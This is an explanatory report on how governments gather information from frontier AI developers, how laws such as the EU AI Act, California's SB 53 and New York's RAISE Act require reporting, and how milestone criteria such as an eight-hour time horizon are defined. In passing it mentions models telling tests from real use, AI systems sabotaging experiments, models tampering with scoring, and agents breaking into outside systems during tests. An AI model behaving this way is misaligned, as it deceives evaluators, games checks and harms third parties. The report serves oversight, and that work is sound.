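# How governments learn about AI progress from industry and estimate when milestones will be reached

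## What governments need to know about AI progress and why they lag behind

Governments learn most of what they know about the newest artificial intelligence (AI) systems from the few companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and their staff test and use the models for weeks or months before public release. Officials who plan for cyber defence, biological security or changes in employment need to know early what the newest models can do and what work developers already use them for. They also need estimates of when AI will reach milestones, which are capabilities defined clearly enough that people can judge whether they have arrived by a stated date. A major law usually takes years to draft and pass, while the best models improve from month to month.

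*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes an information asymmetry between AI developers and governments. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how a model scored on internal tests, but they publish only part of this information. Some of the secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model, but it still leaves governments short of evidence.

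### From training data to release

A current AI model is a network of numerical values, called weights, which developers set by training on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Bengio and colleagues divide this work into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces an unrefined base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it with narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate post-training with tests until the results satisfy them, so they have a good deal of evidence about a model's abilities before it becomes a product. They then add other components, such as web access, filters and a chat interface. Building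 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most researchers cannot replicate one independently.

A developer can then deploy a model internally or externally. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model for its own work, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes it from development, when the model is not yet in operation, and from external deployment, when customers use the model through metered and logged interfaces with limited permissions. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so an outside test of the public version may not show what the model can do inside the company.

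The period of internal use before a model is released or announced varies a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) puts it at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, the only evidence it gives is that METR, a non-profit that measures the autonomous capabilities of AI models, had access for the three weeks before release. OpenAI's own testing may have run longer. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. At that point Anthropic gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan for general release.

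Outsiders usually first learn of a model when its developer announces it and publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. They can see little of data collection and pre-training unless a law or an agreement requires the company to give notice. Evaluators and government bodies that are allowed to test a model before release, known as pre-release access, learn of it somewhat sooner, typically after most of the training is over. Internal use is the hardest stage to observe. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now touch on it, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that developers follow no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally.

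It is unclear whether this delay will grow. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4, but that it may lengthen because a company whose model speeds up AI research may prefer to keep that advantage from competitors. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), only 20 researchers gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public deployment. One participant described a middle course, in which a company never releases its large model but uses the model's outputs to train the cheaper models it sells. Public products would then be a poor guide to the most capable system in existence.

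### Four terms for measuring progress

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, leading models scored above 80% in 2025. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which models often do better in controlled tests than in real work, partly because some models' training data included the test questions.

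**Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Analysts use compute to anticipate capability because larger training runs have tended to produce better models. But outsiders often have to guess at it. For several models, the developers disclosed so little that Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, and such estimates cannot serve as independent evidence of how capable those models are.

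A model's **time horizon** is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For example, an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time has an 80% time horizon of eight hours on such tasks. Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents in late 2025 could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

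A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger measures apply. For example, a rule might require a company to add safeguards once its tests can no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Several developers could no longer rule this out in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such levels as tripwires and notes that companies have not always defined them well, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one.

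### The foresight gap

In 2023 three leading AI developers pledged to give the UK government "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", as quoted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). In the week of the announcement, Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that nobody had yet worked out how the pledge would operate. They also doubted that access would be enough. They described a "foresight gap" in which the government could not see advances in AI capability coming, so it wrote policy in haste after each launch, as it had after ChatGPT.

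Public information was getting scarcer at the time. Developers had usually disclosed the compute and design of large models, but OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone added that more careful safety work before release can also lengthen the time between when a capability exists and when the public learns of it.

Their remedy was a "training run report", which a developer would send to the government in increasingly complete versions, ideally the first at least a month before training and another at least a month before deployment. It would set out the compute the developer planned to use, the tests it ran and the results. They gave three reasons why trying out a finished model could not replace such a report. Company staff run some tests that a government lacks the people and expertise to repeat. Using a model does not reveal some facts,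 such as the amount of compute. And a report can arrive before the model is finished, when officials still have time to prepare. The third reason matters most for anticipating milestones, because by the time officials can try a finished model, its capabilities already exist.

Kolt and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, named three goals for reporting. The first is awareness of risk, since developers, officials and outside experts need to know when and how AI systems fail. The second is better industry practice. Developers can learn from each other's failures and safeguards, and a company that must show its test results to outsiders has less to gain from cutting corners. The third is visibility for regulators, who cannot set sensible rules, or decide what the rules should aim at, without knowing what is being built. To show what can happen without this visibility, the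 paper cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models. It contrasts this with aviation, where regulators have the authority to inspect new aircraft technology in detail.

Who should receive the information depends on which of these goals it serves. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about risks and safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers that also contribute reports. They would restrict details of current and upcoming training runs to government because those details are commercially sensitive. The training-run details are more useful for forecasting, but a government cannot count on finding them in companies' public reports.

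### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States went further than a pledge. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose text appears in the Federal Register (2023). Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to set up mandatory reporting within 90 days, on the authority of the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence. Companies that were developing certain powerful models, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about:

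- ongoing and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and self-replication.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed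 to make the reports quarterly, each covering plans for the following six months, according to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* by the law firm Akin Gump.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which listed 78 orders and memoranda and gave no reason specific to AI. The duty lapsed the month before the release of Grok-3, the first publicly known model above the duty's main threshold. But Grok-3's training almost certainly began while the duty, which also covered planned training, was in force. The federal replacement is weaker. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Congressional Research Service, describes the executive order of June 2026 as expanding voluntary oversight but stopping short of licensing.

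Hastings-Woodhouse observes that even at its strongest, the duty did not require companies to run any particular test or report the emergence of any particular capability, though they did have to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done. A government could have learned from these reports that a very large model was coming without getting a comparable measure of what it could do.

### The evidence dilemma and the order of the work

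Officials must often make decisions about AI risks before good evidence exists, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks. The evidence is also slow to come because some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before release.

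The 10^26 threshold illustrates the danger of early rules. It was simple, and developers could apply it before training began. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable without more training compute, by letting it calculate for longer when it answers a question. The number of models above the threshold is also rising fast. Epoch AI, extrapolating the trend, expected around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of exceptional models would soon cover many. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, accepts that thresholds are imperfect but concludes that lawmakers need them, along with a way to revise or replace them.

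The same paper offers a partial way out of the dilemma. It argues that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened, and it favours policies that generate evidence. A duty to report is one such policy. It does far less harm than a ban or a licence if the fears behind it prove mistaken, and the information it produces improves governments' next decision. However, Mulani and Whittlestone worried that developers might avoid running tests whose results they would have to disclose, and suggested assurances about how the government could use the information.

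An official who keeps a government informed about AI progress has to ask companies for information, obtain it, check it, estimate when milestones will be reached, and report the estimate, in that order. Asking comes first because companies will mostly supply what the question specifies, as the American duty showed. The official obtains the answers through legal powers where they exist, and otherwise through voluntary agreements. The answers need checking because the company has usually done the measuring itself and has an interest in the result; Bommasani and colleagues describe this approach as "trust but verify". Estimating is a separate task because even complete knowledge of today's models would not be enough to tell when the next milestone will arrive. The official then reports the estimate and its uncertainty to decision-makers early enough for them to act on it.

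## Deciding which milestones and measurements to ask about

"How fast is AI advancing?" is too broad a question to put to a company. One developer could answer with a benchmark score and another with its engineers' guess at how much faster they now work, and an official could not compare the two answers even if both were true. To get an answer that someone can check later, the official needs to specify the quantity, the models it covers, the period and the records behind the figure. For example, an official might ask what share of a company's research computing between July and September went to work that AI systems did without step-by-step human direction, and which usage logs show it.

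### Four published lists

Researchers have published several lists of what to ask. Mulani and Whittlestone's 2023 proposal for a UK pilot focuses on capability tests and training compute. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made voluntarily at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and lists eight things a company could share before starting a training run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Jacob Charnock and colleagues) covers models already in use inside a company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how much AI research and engineering AI systems do and how difficult that work is.

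| Subject | Mulani and Whittlestone | Belfield | Charnock and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Training time in chip-hours | Expected start and end of training | How long models work without human steering | How researchers divide their time |
| Compute | Amount, chips, location and provider | Expected amount; cluster location, owner and energy source | Share of internal model use that goes to internally deployed models | How the company divides its compute |
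| Capability | All tests run, with results | Expected level and nearness to a risk threshold | Scores on a few public benchmarks; differences from public models | Tests of AI research ability; trials comparing people and AI |
| Testing and safeguards | Who tested, and how widely | Who will test, with what resources and for how long | Safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Whether human review catches errors; cases of AI subverting research |
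| Role of AI in research | None | None | Kinds of task; share of training-pipeline changes that an expert reviews | Headcount, spending, permissions and use in high-stakes decisions |

The two earlier lists cover a new model's training, while the two from 2026 cover what existing models do for their developer. Officials need both kinds of information because training plans give them advance notice of the next model, and data on internal use help show whether AI is speeding up development of the one after it.

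Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, so a model counts even if customers can also use it. If an official asked only about unreleased models, a company could truthfully leave out a public model that writes much of its training code.

### Training plans and test results

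With expected training dates, government testers know when to have staff ready and other departments know when to prepare. The dates take the company little effort to produce but are commercially sensitive, because a competitor that learned them could bring forward its own release. They can also be misleading, because training runs start late and a model can keep improving after pre-training ends.

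Governments can use training compute to tell whether a training run will cross a legal threshold. Companies already know the figure because they must budget for it, but it has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

Belfield points out that an official can check several of these answers against each other. Training time, compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should stand in some proportion, and a mismatch is a reason to ask more questions. The simplest check needs only multiplication:

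total compute = peak speed of the cluster × fraction of that speed achieved × running time

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at an assumed 40% of that peak, would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. If a company reported 10^26 operations but a 90-day run on that cluster, an official should ask about the difference, because 90 days would allow about 3 × 10^26 operations. The extra time may have an innocent explanation, such as breakdowns or sharing the cluster with other projects.

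An expected capability level is the most useful of Belfield's items for anticipating milestones, and the hardest to verify when the company reports it. Training can produce surprises even when a company forecasts in good faith. A company also has reason to understate its forecast if a high figure would bring more scrutiny, or to overstate it if it is raising money. But the official can compare the forecast with the finished model, and after a few models the company has a track record.

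Tests measure models that already exist. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software work, because forecasters already use them to follow progress towards highly autonomous systems. Both are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing infrastructure. They may also be close to saturation, where the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Chan and colleagues add that high scores may not lead to faster work inside a company. They also note that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

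### Measuring how much research AI systems do

Benchmarks can only suggest that AI could automate research. To learn whether AI has automated research at a company, an official has to ask how the company uses its staff, money and computers.

How a company divides its compute between internal and other uses is the best measurement to start with, because the company can take it from usage records. A growing internal share may mean that AI systems are taking over more of the research. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging over the month before publication, but one large job, such as generating training data, could distort a single month, so a quarterly average would be steadier. Chan and colleagues say that researcher headcount and the capital share, which is the share of research spending that goes to equipment instead of people, are also fairly easy to report. Both can change for reasons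 other than automation, such as a rise in chip prices, which increases the capital share.

Staff surveys are also easy to run, and they can show whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps the teams that make models more capable. But surveys, including those behind Anthropic's published figures on staff productivity, record what employees believe, and an engineer who produces twice as much code may not be making research go twice as fast. Randomised trials, which compare people and AI systems on the same work, would give better evidence but take much more effort. Records of how researchers spend their time fall in between. If staff move from writing code to checking it, AI is probably writing more of it. However, tracking employees' time raises privacy questions.

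Other metrics concern human control. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. A list of what AI systems may do without permission is easy for a company to produce and shows where it has formally handed over control, but not whether the person who gives permission examines the request. Checks of past work would show how many AI errors slipped through, but they take the most effort of any oversight metric. Counts of subversion incidents, in which an AI system undermines the research process, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, can mislead because a company that looks harder will find more. A low count may mean good behaviour or poor monitoring, so the official should ask how the company searched as well as what it found.

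No single metric is conclusive, and Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. For example, they would worry if AI use in high-stakes decisions rose along with defects in AI-generated work. They identify four candidates for confidential reporting to government: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute, and the capital share. An official who can ask only a few questions could start with these four and add the share of AI-made changes that people review.

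### The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was working out how the government would deal with developers. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes plans for companies to give early warnings about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Officials could also learn about progress in months without such failures if companies regularly disclosed AI's role in their research.

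*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had already set out a detailed reporting scheme in August. It would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would report every quarter on the automation of their research. If they discovered a material change between reports, they would have four business days to file a notice. The scheme follows American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and prompt notices of major events.

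The reports would be based on figures that an auditor can check, above all the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of activity. Companies could supplement these figures with their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI systems had replaced. They would also report what share of autonomous outputs a person had examined and whether that review was meaningful, which would expose a company whose staff approve everything without reading it. The blueprint's test for meaningful review includes whether people can step in before the company uses an output, whether they have time to assess the work properly given its volume and speed, and whether the supervisor has enough information to judge safety.

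The scheme also addresses the concern that companies will avoid measurements they would have to disclose. It would penalize companies for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. Its weakest point is that it leaves the measurement rules to a regulator. If an AI agent works for six hours and a person glances at it once, one company might count the work as autonomous and another might not. Until a rule settles such cases, officials can track each company's figures over time but cannot reliably compare companies.

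ARI argues for disclosure partly because people disagree about what automating research will lead to. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the first stage of a feedback loop, while others see it as the use of ordinary tools in work that people still direct. A few years of quarterly figures on compute and human review would show which view the evidence was moving toward, though they would not settle the disagreement.

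### Objections and remedies

Companies' most common objection is that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Training dates and compute hint at release plans and costs, and a change in how a company divides its compute can reveal a new training run long before release. Companies also object to the burden of repeatedly running demanding tests, and argue that disclosure could speed up the race between companies. If one company reports moving much of its compute to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same.

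The concern about burdening companies is the easiest to answer. Belfield argues that companies already have nearly everything on his list, and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of the price of a training run. Charnock and colleagues would ask for new benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to report to a single government body, because repeated requests for the same facts may lower the quality of the answers.

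For trade secrets and racing, the papers offer three main remedies:

- Normalised figures give a change instead of an amount. If a company sets its internal compute in the first quarter at 100 and later reports 180, officials learn that it grew by 80% but not how many chips it used. They also cannot tell whether the company uses more than its competitors.
- A delay can apply to the public alone. Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors and regulators learn at once how an internal model relates to the company's products, and that the public learns a little later. A delay for government as well would defeat the purpose.
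- Confidential filing lets officials see full figures while competitors do not. ARI would keep most of each report secret, require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, and have the government publish industry totals each year.

Some papers call for more openness. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* asks companies to publish information on research automation, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours public disclosure except for particularly sensitive information. Publication lets outside researchers find errors that officials miss, whereas confidential filing leaves that work to the office that receives the reports. In the United States, the obvious recipient is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at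 U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million. Detailed questions are of little use to a government that lacks the people to study the answers, so a short list may serve an understaffed office better than all 14 of Chan and colleagues' metrics.

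### The eight-hour milestone written out in full

Even good measurements leave officials unsure when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes Chan and colleagues' metrics because it is hard to say what value would indicate too much risk. A milestone helps because officials decide in advance which result they are waiting for. They also need resolution criteria, which are the written rules, evidence and judge used to determine whether the milestone has been reached.

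Suppose officials want to know when AI can dependably do a full day of a programmer's work. They could use the statement "An AI model that exists by 31 December 2027 has an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks." This is better than "AI will be able to do a day's programming by the end of 2027," because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the second statement had come true. The first statement needs the following rules.

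| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task set | METR's software tasks as they stand on the day officials pose the question. If METR replaces them, the new set counts once METR has published results for at least one model on both. |
| Human time | The time that skilled people who are new to a task need to complete it. |
| Reliability | METR's central estimate of the 80% time horizon, from single attempts without human help. |
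| Judge | METR. If it stops publishing time horizons, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) decides, using comparable tasks. If neither can test an eligible model, the answer is "undetermined". |
| Date | The model must exist by 31 December 2027. The judge has until 31 March 2028 to publish the result. |
| Cheating | An attempt fails if the model tampers with the scoring, copies a leaked solution or leaves the permitted environment, even if its output passes. |
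| Unreleased models | They count if the judge has tested them. A company's own figure does not settle the question. |

METR is the better judge here because it is independent of the developers and publishes its results, which CAISSI no longer does. The "undetermined" answer prevents a lack of access from being mistaken for a lack of progress. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take expert programmers 1 hour and 10 minutes. Eight hours is nearly seven times as long, though developers have released stronger models since. How long it should take to close the gap is a separate calculation from the trend.

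### How one changed term changes the answer

The success rate makes the largest difference. A model whose chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 8/(8 + *t*) would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks, 67% of four-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is eight hours, so it would meet the eight-hour milestone if the rule required 50% reliability. Its 80% time horizon is only two hours, which would have to double twice to meet the milestone at 80% reliability. A report that "AI can now do eight-hour tasks" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the success rate.

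When a model's score is close to the threshold, the way cheating is counted can decide whether it reaches the milestone. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks and passes 84, but a reviewer finds that it tampered with the scoring in nine of the passes. If the judge ignores the tampering, the model scores 84% and reaches the milestone. Under the rule above, those nine count as failures, so the model scores 75% and misses. If the judge instead discards the nine attempts, the model has 75 passes in 91 attempts, or 82%, and reaches the milestone. A company and an outside evaluator could therefore both report the same test honestly and disagree about whether the model reached the milestone.

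The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds on 56% of single attempts would succeed at least once in two attempts about 81% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A developer that reports the better of two attempts could therefore claim the milestone for an unreliable model. The result can also depend on whose time is used to measure a task's length. A software maintainer may need two hours for a repair that takes a skilled newcomer eight. If the rule used the maintainer's time, the repair would count as a two-hour task, and a model would have to complete much harder work to qualify.

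Whether a milestone question counts unreleased models can change both the date and the answer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. If a model like that were the first to reach the milestone, a rule that counted any model would date the milestone to the internal use. A rule that counted only models on general release might leave the question open for months or settle it as "no". Officials who plan for cyber defence need the rule that counts any model, because a model can do harm or be stolen before customers have access to it. Those who plan for changes in employment may care more about general release, since most employers can use only what is on sale.

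## Regular reports and inquiries that the law requires

Frontier developers can decline to answer most questions from officials unless a law requires them to reply. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed laws requiring the largest developers to report on their models. Lawmakers wrote these laws mainly to reduce severe risks, so officials who want to know how fast AI is improving have to infer it from safety documents.

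### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. The EU's guidelines set the threshold for such models at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the main threshold in the American order of 2023.

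A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after a model passes the 10^25 threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice could therefore arrive during training, but officials would learn little from it about the model's abilities.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the later steps in more detail. Developers may sign this voluntary code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories send two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

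- A safety and security framework explains how the company assesses and limits risks, and includes its forecast of when its models will reach a higher level of risk. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that.
- A model report describes one model's risks, tests and safeguards, and any evaluation by outsiders. It is due before release, and the company must update it as the risks change.

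The AI Office should therefore have a current framework about five weeks after the first notice, but it may not see test results until shortly before release.

The Commission must protect trade secrets in the information it receives, and the public sees summaries at most. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

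### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must produce:

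- a public framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
- a public transparency report, no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model, which summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

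The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as the danger that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. A company can therefore comply without reporting that its model now does most of the company's programming, unless it considers that a catastrophic risk.

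To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company can give a model to outside testers without having to publish anything. If even a few chosen customers may use the model for their own work, the company has deployed it and must publish a transparency report.

Only the quarterly summary gives the state regular information about models that nobody outside the company can use. The original bill was stricter, but legislators took the assessments of internal models out of the public disclosures, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Companies now send the summaries through a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the agency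 must limit access to staff who need to see them.

The final wording gives companies considerable discretion over what they report and when. The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has not yet assessed a model has nothing to summarise. A company may also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one of its own by telling Cal OES in writing. The provision that expressly lets Cal OES pass incident reports and staff complaints to the federal government does not mention the internal-use summaries, so federal officials cannot assume they will receive them.

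Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

### Carnegie's report on carrying out SB 53

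*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on how to carry out the law. It describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because companies must disclose the evidence behind their risk management and government bodies can then check it.

Cal OES and other agencies still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports to prioritize. The authors expect these early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years. To help settle which companies are covered, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the state left the definition unchanged, Cal OES would soon have more documents to read from companies well behind the frontier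 without learning more about the most capable systems.

The level of detail in the frameworks matters just as much for tracking progress. If a framework names a test for cyberattack ability and the score at which the company will add safeguards, officials can see how close each new model comes to that score. They have nothing to compare from year to year if the framework only promises "appropriate" tests.

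SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Cal OES receives a summary, but the law gives it no power to test the model or demand the full assessment. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. One of them has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, so their report's ideas may well influence both the agency and a company it oversees.

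### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the act's definitions, duties and penalties at first differed markedly from those in California's law, and that an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. The act now covers the same class of large developers and requires them to publish frameworks and report incidents. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

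Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The accounting firm KPMG describes it as based on the other two states' laws. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, and report critical incidents to the state. Starting in 2028, they must also have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. No other American jurisdiction requires such audits, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

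A compliance audit shows whether a company kept its own promises, not how capable its models are. It could still help officials judge the other reports. If an auditor found that a company had skipped the assessments in its framework, officials would have reason to doubt its reassuring summaries.

### Requests and investigations

Regular reports contain only what lawmakers thought to require when they wrote the law, so an authority needs a separate power to ask about anything new. *Article 91* of the AI Act gives the European Commission this power. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, and the company must answer. The Commission can ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act, so it could not, for example, demand a company's hiring plans out of curiosity. It can ask developers of systemic-risk models for test results,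 because the Act requires them to evaluate those models.

The AI Office used this power within a month of receiving it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents developers and dealt with the AI Office directly. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a "simple" request in other parts of EU law, but Article 91 has no such exception, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

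One group of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged those documents insufficient.

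If the company's answers are also insufficient, the European Commission can test the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

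Outsiders can't easily judge how much these powers have produced. A Commission spokesman told AFP that companies had already handed over information because of the rules, but he gave no details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The AI Office has about 125 staff. The same article reports that American export control orders made the EU wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and such delays make a legal right to test models less useful.

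American authorities can also require companies to answer questions without a law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order a company to file a written report on its business practices even if it does not suspect a violation. If it does suspect one, it can issue civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. In September 2026 Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency could obtain records that no state receives, such as internal test results that contradict a company's public claims. But its investigators will look for harm to consumers or competition, and the law restricts what they can share.

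Lawsuits are even slower. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. This may produce a very full account of what a model did, but probably long after the company has replaced the model.

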